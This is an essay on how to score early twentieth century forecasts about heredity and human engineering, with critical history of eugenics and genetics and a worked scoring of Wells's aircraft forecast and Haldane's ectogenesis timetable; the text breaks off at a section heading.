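# The track record of early twentieth century forecasts about heredity and human engineering

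## Heredity and its forecasters, 1890 to 1940

Between about 1890 and 1940, biologists, campaigners and popular writers, mostly in Britain and the United States, publicly predicted what science would discover about human heredity, whether people could be bred or altered as farmers breed livestock, and how soon societies would accept such practices. Many supported eugenics, the programme of changing a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. The London polymath Francis Galton had coined the word in 1883. The science changed a great deal in that time. Nobody used the word "gene" in 1890. By 1940 geneticists had mapped many genes on the chromosomes of the fruit fly, though they still did not know what a gene was made of.

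### Galton, Weismann and the case for breeding

Galton argued for eugenics before he coined the word. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he noted that breeders could fix speed in horses and dogs by careful selection. He believed that human ability was inherited under the same limits as bodily form, so "judicious marriages during several consecutive generations" would produce a highly gifted race. He also warned that ordinary social forces were already degrading human nature. Forecasters repeated both the promise and the warning for the next seventy years.

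Galton also collected the heights of parents and their grown children, and found that tall couples had children who were taller than average but shorter than their parents. He estimated that the children's difference from the population mean was two-thirds of their parents' average difference. In an example from *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, parents who average 9 cm above the mean should have children who average about 6 cm above it. By this estimate, choosing the parents does shift the next generation, though by less than the parents' own advantage. Galton himself thought selection could make only minor changes within a species, as the historian Peter Bowler notes in the British Academy's *How the history of genetics charts the rise and fall of eugenics* (2019), but some of his followers expected far more.

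The German biologist August Weismann, whose *Essays upon heredity and kindred biological problems* appeared in English in 1889, discredited the main alternative to breeding as a way to improve human heredity. Many naturalists, including Charles Darwin, had believed that changes acquired during life could pass to offspring. Weismann argued that only the germ cells (eggs and sperm) carry the hereditary material, which he called the germ plasm, and that nothing that happens to the rest of the body can alter it. He cut the tails off mice for several generations, and every litter still grew tails. Removing tails was a poor test of whether the effects of schooling could be inherited, but the result was a setback for social reformers, who, according to *Human dignity in the Nazi era*, had hoped that the benefits of education would pass to later generations.

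If Weismann was right, each generation had to be taught afresh, and only breeding could make a lasting difference. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett drew that conclusion in *Mendelism* (1905), an early textbook, where he wrote, "Education is to man what manure is to the pea." *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026), a review of British geneticists' dealings with the eugenics movement, reprints the passage.

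### Peas, flies and the gene

In 1866 Gregor Mendel, an Augustinian friar in Brünn (now Brno), published the results of crossing pea varieties that differed in some clear way, such as having yellow or green seeds. The hybrid seeds were all yellow, not the yellowish-green blend most biologists would have expected. When Mendel bred the hybrids together, the green color returned unchanged in about a quarter of the next generation. Hardly anyone noticed his work until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently confirmed his results. William Bateson at Cambridge became Mendel's chief champion and named the new science "genetics" in 1905.

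Mendel's ratios make sense if every plant has two copies of whatever determines seed colour and passes one of them, at random, to each offspring. Yellow is *dominant*, meaning that one copy is enough for it to show, while green is *recessive* and shows only when the seed receives the green version from both parents. In 1909 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen named the unit being passed on the *gene*. He wanted a word "completely free from any hypothesis", as translated in *Queer Genes*, because nobody knew what the unit was.

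A *carrier* has one copy of a recessive variant and can pass it on without showing the trait. For example, recessive variants cause phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that damages the brain if untreated. Parents who are carriers usually do not know it. If both are carriers, their child has a one in four chance of having the disorder, a one in two chance of being a carrier, and a one in four chance of having no copy.

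Carriers of a recessive gene show no sign of it, which made the idea of recessive inheritance easy to abuse. American eugenicists applied it to "feeble-mindedness", a period label for supposed low mental ability that officials and researchers used loosely and often unjustly. The historian Garland Allen (2011) reports in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* that when two apparently normal parents had a child classed as feeble-minded, investigators assumed that both parents were carriers. They then searched the family history for other relatives who might fit the label, relying on scraps of description. Investigators using such a method could find a recessive gene almost anywhere.

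Better-supported work came from Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University in New York. In 1910 Morgan found a male fruit fly with white eyes instead of red. He bred it, and among its grandchildren only males had white eyes. The pattern fitted a recessive gene on the X chromosome, of which males have one copy and females two. Morgan's group then showed that paired chromosomes exchange pieces when eggs and sperm form. Genes far apart on a chromosome are separated more often than genes close together, so the group used the frequency of separation to map the distances between genes. Liu (2026), in *100 years of the theory of the gene*, dates the full statement of the theory to Morgan's 1926 book.

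### Fisher's reconciliation and Muller's X-rays

Mendel's units explained why peas are either yellow or green. Galton's followers, led by the statisticians Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon, doubted that the units could also explain traits that vary smoothly, such as human height, and they quarrelled with Bateson's camp for years. Ronald Fisher, a young mathematician, largely settled the matter in 1918.

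His solution was to suppose that many genes each have a small effect. If a gene has a "tall" version that adds one centimetre per copy, and both versions are equally common, people fall into three heights in the proportions 1:2:1. Two such genes give five heights, in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1. Ten give twenty-one, and small differences in diet and health blur the steps into a smooth curve. A trait shaped by many genes in this way is called *polygenic*, and height is the standard example.

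Fisher also worked out how to divide variation among its causes. The concept of *heritability* comes from this work and means the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is associated with genetic differences. If genetic differences account for 30 units of the variance in height and everything else accounts for 10, heritability is 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If all the children were then fed equally well, so that the other causes shrank to 2 units, heritability would rise to about 0.94 without any change in their genes.

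Fisher's method estimated heritability from the resemblance between relatives. *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating* shows that if gene effects add up, people mate at random and relatives resemble each other only because they share genes, the correlation between two relatives depends only on heritability and how closely they are related. For a parent and child, whose relatedness is one half, a heritability of 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.4. But families also share meals, schools and incomes, and a researcher who ignores this will overestimate the influence of heredity.

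A highly heritable trait can still change with the environment. Popenoe and Johnson (1918) illustrated this well in *Applied Eugenics*, a textbook of the American eugenics movement, with a strain of Morgan's flies. The flies usually produced offspring with extra legs in cold weather and practically normal ones in hot weather, though the inherited factor was the same. Popenoe and Johnson understood the example, yet a few paragraphs later they wrote of human abilities that "nature says the first and last word".

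The work described so far concerned the sorting of existing genes. Hermann Muller, a former member of Morgan's group, showed that people could change them. Gleason's *Hermann Joseph Muller's Study of X-rays as a Mutagen, (1926-1927)* describes three experiments in 1926 and 1927 in which Muller exposed fruit flies to X-rays, mated them and counted the mutations, or changes in genes, among their offspring. His paper *Artificial transmutation of the gene* (1927) caused a public sensation because the hereditary material now seemed to be within human control. X-rays only made mutations more frequent, however, and neither Muller nor anyone else could choose which ones occurred.

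### What nobody yet knew

Most biologists who had a view on what genes were made of were wrong. Morgan guessed that a gene was a protein particle about 0.2 microns across. This was reasonable because proteins come in many varieties, as genes seemed to, while chemists thought of DNA as a dull molecule with four components in roughly equal amounts. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, writes that nobody in the 1930s imagined a link between genes and DNA. Oswald Avery and two colleagues published the evidence for that link in 1944, but a 1961 paper in *Nature* still allowed that genes might be made of protein.

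How genes acted was just as poorly understood. Morgan acknowledged that his theory "states nothing" about how a gene leads to the finished characteristic. George Beadle and Edward Tatum proposed in 1941 that each gene might control one chemical reaction by producing an enzyme. Before that, anyone who predicted the deliberate redesign of human traits did so without knowing how genes produced them.

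Early eugenicists who spoke of one gene for intellect were wrong by a factor of thousands. Fisher's mathematics allowed for very many genes behind a human ability but could not be used to count them, because fewer than ten already give a close approximation to his model, as *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* points out. Counting them required studies that compare millions of genetic variants across very large numbers of people. The first large study of years of education, published in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, which together explained about 0.02% of the differences in schooling. Later studies of up to three million people found thousands of variants, according to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*.

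### The forecasters

The forecasters fall into three groups that overlap considerably. Laboratory geneticists such as Bateson, Morgan and Muller mostly predicted the course of research, and some did so very well. Muller argued in 1922 that biologists would learn the nature of the hereditary material from bacteria and the viruses that infect them, rather than from the fruit flies he studied. His prediction, which Haber (2023) calls remarkable in *101 years ago*, came true within about twenty years.

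Eugenicists had institutions and a programme. In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport directed the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which opened in 1910 with money from the Harriman family. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, edited the movement's *Eugenical News*. In Britain, the Eugenics Education Society, founded in 1907, had more than a thousand members by the First World War. Major Leonard Darwin, a son of Charles Darwin, was its president for years.

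The third group wrote about the future for the general public. The novelist H. G. Wells forecast the coming century in *Anticipations* (1901). The physiologist and geneticist J. B. S. Haldane followed in 1923 with *Daedalus*, a short book that included a timetable for growing children outside the body. *Daedalus* inspired To-day and To-morrow, a series of more than 100 small volumes. In that series, Bertrand Russell answered Haldane with *Icarus* (1924), which was much gloomier about what governments would do with science. Dora Russell wrote about women, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote about space stations and brains kept alive in machines.

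Max Saunders, a literary scholar who has studied the series, lists its successes and failures in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. Archibald Low foresaw a pocket wireless set for talking to friends in the street. In 1928, just as sound films were arriving, Ernest Betts declared that films would still be silent in a hundred years. None of the contributors foresaw the electronic computer. Saunders selected these examples from a very large number of predictions, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

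Several people belonged to more than one group. Fisher helped found the Cambridge University Eugenics Society as a student. During the First World War, Leonard Darwin arranged for him to receive £100 a year and his train fares for a quarter of his working time, and Fisher wrote part of his early work, including the 1918 paper, at the Eugenics Education Society's offices. Muller published his own plan for human breeding, *Out of the Night*, in 1935. Haldane belonged to all three groups. He sat on the founding council of Oxford's eugenics society in 1913, wrote *Daedalus*, and led the Genetical Society, the British geneticists' professional body, from 1932 to 1936.

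Forecasts were often also advocacy. The sociologist Edward Ross, introducing *Applied Eugenics*, suggested that the war might advance eugenic policies as far by 1950 as they would otherwise have advanced by 2000. In the same few pages he urged the book on lawmakers, judges, clergymen and immigration inspectors. It is hard to tell how much of his confidence was sincere and how much was meant to encourage readers to support the cause.

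Some of these forecasts did serious harm. Governments and courts used predictions of inherited decline to justify coercion, including compulsory sterilisation in the United States and Germany. Geneticists' testimony helped win the 1927 Supreme Court ruling that upheld the American laws. In Germany, as Aylward and colleagues put it, measures that geneticists backed eventually opened the path to mass murder.

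### A divided profession

Geneticists were nevertheless "far from unanimous" about eugenics, according to Aylward and colleagues, who illustrate this with three presidents of the Genetical Society. Fisher supported eugenics from his student days until his death. Haldane attacked its class prejudice and its American excesses, yet stayed open all his life to the scientific control of human evolution. Saunders makes him sound more of an opponent, but the review, which draws on Haldane's letters and essays, is the better guide. Lionel Penrose, a physician who came to genetics through psychiatry, rejected eugenics outright, and as Galton Professor of Eugenics in London he had the word removed from his department's name. The reviewers picked these three for contrast, so they show how widely opinion ranged but not how many geneticists held each view.

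Training seems to have mattered. Fisher learned his genetics from the Cambridge books of Bateson and Punnett, in which genes determined traits. Haldane attended lectures at Oxford in the tradition of Weldon, who had taught that heredity and environment together shape every visible trait.

In 1919 Davenport explained the love of the sea in naval families as a recessive trait carried on the X chromosome. American critics were blunt about claims of this kind. Morgan wrote in 1925 that it was extravagant to claim a single gene for feeble-mindedness until someone could say where the condition began and ended. He added that families with long records of crime and drink had lived in demoralising conditions, which might have passed the trouble on without genes. Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins University had declared the idea of one gene for each characteristic dead the year before. Some of the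 sharpest attacks came from inside the movement. David Heron, a convinced eugenicist in Pearson's London laboratory, complained in 1913 that the American papers were careless, contradictory and biased towards Mendel. Allen collected these objections to show that they existed at the time, and they do show that a reader in the 1920s could have doubted Davenport without hindsight.

Bateson sympathised with the aims of eugenics but never joined the Eugenics Education Society, because he thought a young science should keep clear of its applications. The Genetical Society, which he co-founded, also stayed silent. In 1930 the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman complained to *The Times* that geneticists had stood aloof from the eugenicists and were now suffering for it. In 1934, after a Nazi official had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood", a member proposed letting the Society's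 committee comment on claims about heredity in the press. Haldane, then president, privately agreed but feared a split. The members rejected the motion by ten votes to five.

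## Which statements count as forecasts and how to score them

Ernest Betts's forecast of another century of silent films runs until 2028, but we can already score it as wrong. Most of what biologists and eugenicists wrote about heredity between 1890 and 1940 is harder to score because they left out dates, mixed prediction with campaigning, or described what would happen if governments took their advice. Careful readers can disagree even about dated forecasts. In 1997 Justin Rye judged the American novelist Robert Heinlein's predictions for the year 2000 laughably inaccurate, while Wright, in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, called the same predictions "both bold and accurate".

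Setting the rules in advance does not remove such disagreements, but it does show which choices cause them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the statements by kind.
2. Fix the date, the place and what would count as fulfilment.
3. Score timing, feasibility and uptake separately.
4. Record whether the stated mechanism was right.
5. Name a baseline, such as "nothing changes", and ask whether the forecaster beat it.

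### Forecasts, plans, warnings and stories

An unconditional forecast says that something will happen, while a *conditional forecast* says what would happen if people adopted some policy or practice. Galton's promise of a gifted race through judicious marriages is conditional. Nobody arranged the marriages, so the absence of such a race does not count against him. A scorer can still check whether selection of that kind would have had an effect of that size.

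A plan describes what its writer wants, so Muller's scheme for human breeding in *Out of the Night* counts as a forecast only where he also says that people will carry it out. If a disaster that someone warned of never came, the warning was wrong if nobody took the recommended precautions, but it may still have been sound if a government took them, because they may have prevented the disaster.

Fiction does not count as a forecast, although Haldane's timetable for birth outside the body is a borderline case because he put it in an imaginary student's essay. Wells (1902) also separated forecasts from fiction. In the second edition of *Anticipations*, he called the book a "sincerely intended forecast" and complained that earlier writers had nearly always put their forecasts into stories, where satire was too tempting.

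### Fixing the terms

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He gave seven reasons, of which the most basic is vagueness. Somebody predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Another 1964 prediction was that a central data store would have "wide access" by 1991, which could be true of several different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to score by comparison. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few per cent too high.

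Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted how many Americans would be aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

The scorer should write down what would make a forecast true or false before looking up the outcome. If the wording allows two reasonable readings, the scorer should record and score both. Place matters a good deal for eugenics, since a forecast that "society" would accept compulsory sterilisation would be right for Indiana and wrong for England. A statement that something "may" happen gets no credit, because no outcome could make it false.

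### Timing, feasibility and uptake

Around 1960 the British writer Arthur C. Clarke predicted that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients", and that every hospital could then call on the best specialists. Arb Research, a consultancy that scored hundreds of old predictions in 2022, gave this no points and noted that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy". Yet in 2001 surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke was right that remote surgery was possible but has so far been wrong about how widely hospitals would use it. Feasibility and uptake therefore need separate scores. Scientific American drew a similar distinction for the forecasts that the American writer Isaac Asimov made in 1964. Some of them, such as a worldwide campaign for birth control, failed for lack of will rather than technology.

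For timing, the *timing ratio* is the number of years from the forecast to the event, divided by the number of years the forecaster allowed:

timing ratio = (year of event − year of forecast) ÷ (year predicted − year of forecast)

A ratio of 1 means the event came exactly on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as the forecaster allowed. In a 1986 book about life in 2019, Clarke expected that computers able to write programs would be on sale by then. Arb gave him no points for this either. Paid coding assistants went on general sale in 2022, 36 years after the book instead of 33, which gives a ratio of 1.09.

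If a predicted event has not happened yet, the forecast's ratio can be given only as a minimum, which rises every year. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two failed predictions made in 1960. In one, somebody predicts an unlikely event for 2010 and it happens in 2011. In the other, somebody predicts it for 1965 and it has still not happened. Both are wrong, but the first has a ratio of 51/50, or 1.02. The second has a minimum of 66/5 in 2026, so it is recorded as "at least 13.2".

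If some of the ratios in a set are only minimums, a scorer can't calculate their mean but can often still find the median. If five forecasts score 0.6, 1.1, 1.8, at least 2.5 and at least 4, the median is 1.8 however late the last two events turn out to be. The ratio exaggerates small delays in short forecasts. An event forecast for one year ahead that takes three years scores 3, while an event forecast for 100 years ahead that takes 150 years scores 1.5. Scorers should therefore report the delay in years alongside the ratio. A forecast without a date gets no ratio, but a scorer can still judge its feasibility and uptake.

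### Mechanisms and baselines

A forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. In 1998 Patrick Dixon predicted that people who were serious about their data would back it up online. They do, but Dixon's reason was that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded well-known futurists in 2022, points out that portable disks with far more capacity were already common, and that people later chose online backup because it was convenient. Dixon's forecast counts as correct but is also marked with a *mechanism error*, because his faulty reasoning matters to anyone deciding whether to trust his next forecast.

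Comparing forecasts with a baseline keeps easy ones from earning too much credit. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, and Luu explains that he mostly takes the safe side of bets that other people should not have offered. In 2008, for example, Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won with a month to spare. Someone who assumed that nothing would change would also have won that bet. Caplan shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but his perfect score is little evidence of whether he can foresee a big change.

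The ideal baseline would be a poll taken at the time or a projection of the existing trend, but Muehlhauser notes that old forecasts rarely come with either. There is usually no known chance rate either. A person guessing among three possible answers would be right a third of the time, but nobody knows how often a random guesser would have predicted the pocket telephone. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer review of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, argues that even 30% true is much better than chance because the claims were not yes-or-no questions. That is probably right, but nobody can say how much better. For heredity, a baseline of "nothing changes" is at least simple to apply. It compares the forecaster's score with that of a reader who expected the laws, customs and techniques of the forecaster's own day to continue.

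### Confidence without probabilities

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecasts come true. If someone makes 100 forecasts with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should come true. If only 50 do, the forecaster was badly overconfident. Someone who had claimed 50% confidence in each would be well calibrated with the same result.

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, came close to stating how confident they were when they listed, in *The Year 2000* (1967), 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45% passed, meaning they averaged "okay" or better. Inexpensive worldwide communication and business computers were rated highest, and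 human hibernation was among the lowest.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They wrote that they would "probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five (odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%). If everything on this second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the first hundred innovations a probability above 83%. On that reading, they expected about twice as many successes as they got. Untrained people do better than this on general knowledge questions, where they are right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim 90% confidence. The inference is good but not conclusive, because Kahn and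 Wiener also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

Almost nobody between 1890 and 1940 attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts. They wrote "certainly", "probably" or "before long", and Muehlhauser warns that people use such words for hugely varying degrees of confidence. Scoring "probably" as 70% would therefore give a precise result with no basis. It is safer to check whether the forecasts a writer called certain came true more often than those the same writer called probable. If they did not, the writer's confident tone was no guide to accuracy. Extreme overconfidence can also be identified without assigning numbers, as when a writer calls ten things certain and gets only four right.

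Calibration also depends on forecasters trying to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that most had little reason to try because nobody planned to check their forecasts, and many eugenicists were also campaigning.

### Arb's scoring of three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned Arb to score predictions by the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because he wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. Arb's staff collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and extracted every prediction they could find. They gave a prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.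 Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones.

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Its percentages leave out the middle category. The last column below includes those predictions and counts them all as misses.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out the middle | Right, counting the middle as wrong |
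|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the difficult predictions, rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong. Very few predictions remain if they must also be purely technical and carry a definite date. Asimov then has 5 right, 1 wrong and 4 in the middle, so his success rate is 83% if the middle four are excluded and 50% if they are counted as misses.

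Individual scores were also open to argument, and Arb paid readers for corrections. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery), and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb read this as a forecast of commercial travel between planets. One reader, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be ready if somebody funded it. Arb's data collector replied that "cash on delivery" suggests an ordinary customer rather than a government. Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar network with an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this prediction correct, then changed it to ambiguous after the same reader objected, but the reader still thought it was clearly wrong.

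### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky thought the combined record of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein looked "fine". Asimov impressed him, Clarke seemed solid and Heinlein did badly. Luu came to nearly the opposite view of futurists in general. He took the names on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others made predictions too vague to grade.

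Luu and Arb disagree partly about near misses. Luu leaves out ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as misses. Arb put the two in one category, so Luu's rule would give a result somewhere between the last two columns of the table. That would lower Asimov's score by at most nine percentage points and Heinlein's by about three. The change is too small to reduce 44% to 10%, and Luu accepts that the three novelists still did much better than the futurists he scored.

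Vague predictions are a bigger problem for scoring. Arb marked as right a statement that computers "may well" help people to be creative, and another that the effects of pollution would become more apparent. Luu would not have graded either, because the first could not be wrong and the second only says that a trend will continue. He also objects to comparing a success rate based on such claims with one for precise forecasts. He is right about this, because a vague claim has many more ways to succeed, and Arb itself reported that the predictions were usually very vague.

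The two men also looked at mostly different people. Only Kurzweil appears in both discussions, and the disagreement about him is over how to count votes. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false, and the published summary gave 12% as true. Luu noticed that this figure came from adding up all the individual votes, although some volunteers had skipped questions. Averaging the votes for each prediction and rounding to the nearest rating leaves only 3 of the 105 as true. The LessWrong post on Luu also counted 3 when the average had to be very close to "true", but 6 when the median vote had to be "true" and 14 when "true" only had to be the most common vote. Luu was right to reject the 12%, but his own 3 is the lowest of these counts, and his method lets a few dissenting voters keep a prediction from counting as true.

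The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. Luu wants to know which methods of prediction work, so he needs each claim to be judged as written. Karnofsky asks whether a reasonably thoughtful person can say anything about the distant future that is neither obvious nor wrong. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident but treats overconfidence as a separate fault. A near miss is useful evidence for his question if we know how near it was. A timing ratio records this, at least for events that came late, but Arb's single point does not. Scoring each forecast under both a strict and a lenient rule keeps the two questions separate.

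### Automatic scoring

Arb's study took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for dozens of geneticists would be a lot of work. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of Sage, a group that builds forecasting tools, tested whether language models could do part of it. He used a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. OpenAI's o1 model extracted 15, some of them duplicates, and matched 10 of Arb's. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score, so it agreed with Arb on both the prediction and the score in half of the 14 cases. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the model's harsher scores closer to Arb's, so this agreement is not fully independent.

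The trial covered one article, and o1 is a 2024 model, far behind those of late 2026. In January 2025 Spicer asked readers of *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see* to suggest other people to score. He was unsure whether the method would work on texts whose predictions are only implied. Much eugenic writing is like this. For example, a chapter on the birth rate of the poor may clearly imply a forecast without ever stating it.

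### Remembered predictions

People who think the future is predictable tend to list old forecasts that came true, while those who disagree list absurd ones, so neither list shows how often forecasts succeed. Luu points out that someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has a success rate of 4% but can still cite 20 successes. Arb avoided the worst of this selection bias by collecting every prediction it could find in a large body of text. But choosing the authors by fame may have brought some of the bias back, as a commenter on Karnofsky's essay suggested, since readers may be less likely to remember a science fiction writer whose imagined future now looks silly.

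The same thing has happened to the writers on heredity. Anthologies and obituaries preserve Muller's remark about bacteria and viruses, and histories of eugenics preserve Davenport's proposed gene for love of the sea. The best remedy is to score every forecast in a whole book or lecture, including the dull ones.

Hindsight also distorts the scoring. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realised that it had come true under a different name. One of his examples is a prediction that doctors would graft genes into the pancreas so that diabetics could make their own insulin, which sounds like a fantasy of its period but resembles gene therapy. The opposite mistake is to call a successful forecast obvious because its result is now familiar. Arb's difficulty ratings are vulnerable to this mistake because the raters knew the outcomes and had to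 guess what would have surprised a reader decades earlier.

### A worked example: Wells on military aircraft

*Anticipations* first appeared in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. In it, Wells predicted that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950 and that armed forces would then certainly adopt it. This is an unconditional forecast with a date. He named no country, so a reasonable test is whether any major power was regularly using aeroplanes in war by 1950.

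Under a lenient rule, Wells gets full marks for feasibility and uptake. Italian airmen dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and by 1915 several armies were using aircraft routinely. The first use in war came 10 years into the 49 he allowed, a timing ratio of 0.20, and routine use came after 14 years, a ratio of 0.29. Since he gave a latest date, any ratio up to 1 is a success, but ratios this low mean that he was much too cautious. He also beat the baseline of assuming no change, which in 1901 meant predicting no military aeroplanes.

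A strict scorer would hold Wells to his description of how these machines would fly and fight, which was wrong. He imagined a craft that would contract its gas bladders and dive "like a knife" at enemy balloons, ramming them with a steel prow. Aeroplanes had no gas bladders, and air forces won their battles with guns. Wells was right about what control of the air would do for an army. He said the winning side would watch the enemy's movements from above and drop explosives behind the lines, and this happened. If the whole passage counts as one forecast, a strict scorer would mark it as a miss. If it counts as three, covering military aeroplanes, bombing and ramming, he gets two out of three. Strict scoring also excludes some of his errors, because a scorer who gives no credit for "may" cannot penalise Wells for writing that the ram would "conceivably" be the most important weapon.

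In the same chapter Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea", and that ships sent out to destroy commerce would not last long. German submarines sank thousands of merchant ships in the First World War. Wells can look like a prophet or a fool depending on whether a writer quotes only the passage on aeroplanes or only the one on submarines. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, went through the book's dozens of predictions and, according to The Wilson Quarterly, judged about 80% to be at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". The 80% figure is lenient, since even the ramming aeroplane could pass as partly right.

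## Scoring Haldane's timetable for birth outside the body

On 4 February 1923 Haldane, then a reader in biochemistry at Cambridge, gave a lecture to a university society called the Heretics. The published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), introduced the word *ectogenesis* for growing a child outside the body from conception to birth, and predicted when it would happen. Haldane promised to make no prophecies rasher than Wells's forecast of military aircraft by 1950, which came true decades early. All of Haldane's dates for ectogenesis have passed, and no one has yet achieved it.

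### How seriously Haldane meant the dates

Haldane put the dates in an imaginary essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" of 2073, 150 years after the lecture, and filled it with jokes. In the essay, an artificial purple alga escapes into the Atlantic, turns the surface to jelly for two months and leaves the sea permanently purple. The extra fish make England so rich that the coal miners' union enters a horse for the Derby. Haldane himself appears as a man who grew rat embryos in serum for ten days in 1925 and got no further. Progress Educational Trust's *JBS Haldane and the birth of IVF* (2023) treats the passage as science fiction, and on that view nobody should score it.

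But Haldane also commented in his own voice. He introduced the essay as "a few obvious developments which seem probable" given the state of biology at the time. Afterwards he called ectogenesis "neither impossible nor improbable" and wrote that biology would "probably be applied on lines roughly resembling the above". He thought it almost hopeless to predict exact details, but insisted that recent work already foreshadowed every practical advance he had predicted.

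The fairest reading is that Haldane forecast ectogenesis and its wide use, qualified by "probably", and chose the dates to show the pace he had in mind. His score depends heavily on the deadline. If it is 1951, the essay's date for the first child, he allowed 28 years, and after 103 years without success the timing ratio is at least 3.7. The forecast is not yet due if the deadline is 2073, which allows 150 years.

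### The dated claims

In Haldane's *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future* (1923), a scientist named Clark first grows a pig outside the body. The American edition dates this to 1940 and an online transcription to 1946, so the table gives both. Dupont and Schwarz then take an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident, keep it alive for five years, fertilise several of its eggs and produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951. France officially adopts the method and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year. By 2073, less than 30% of children in England are "born of woman".

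| Claim | Date in the essay | Years allowed | Position in late 2026 | Delay | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig grown outside the body | 1940 or 1946 | 17 or 23 | Not achieved | At least 86 or 80 years | At least 6.1 or 4.5 |
| First ectogenetic child, strictly read | 1951 | 28 | Not achieved | At least 75 years | At least 3.7 |
| The same, with IVF counted as success | 1951 | 28 | First birth in 1978 | 27 years | 2.0 |
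| 60,000 such births a year in France | 1968 | 45 | None | At least 58 years | At least 2.3 |
| Under 30% of English children born of woman | 2073 | 150 | None so far | Not yet due | Not yet due |

The missed deadlines are related. France could not produce 60,000 ectogenetic children before anyone had produced one, so counting the pig, the child and the French programme separately penalises Haldane three times for much the same mistake. The French claim has a lower ratio than the claim about the first child only because its deadline was later.

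Whether IVF (in vitro fertilisation, in which an egg meets sperm in a laboratory dish) should count is debatable. Pinteric (2025), in the embryology encyclopedia article *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*, calls Haldane's predictions prescient and says that he foresaw IVF. Haldane did describe fertilising human eggs outside the body, and more than 500,000 babies conceived by IVF and related methods are now born each year. But Louise Brown, the first of them, spent only two to three days outside a human body before birth, about 1% of the roughly 266 days that Haldane forecast would all take place there. He therefore gets credit for one stage of ectogenesis, with a ratio of 2, and none for the whole.

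Someone in 1923 who assumed that nothing would change would have been right about every one of these deadlines so far, but would have missed IVF. Haldane was therefore more accurate than that baseline about where research was heading and less accurate about dates.

Haldane's reason for expecting rapid adoption was also wrong. He supposed that by 1951 deaths would exceed births in most civilised countries, making a new supply of children welcome. But 1951 was in the middle of the baby boom, and births comfortably outnumbered deaths in Britain, France and the United States.

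### Fertilising the egg

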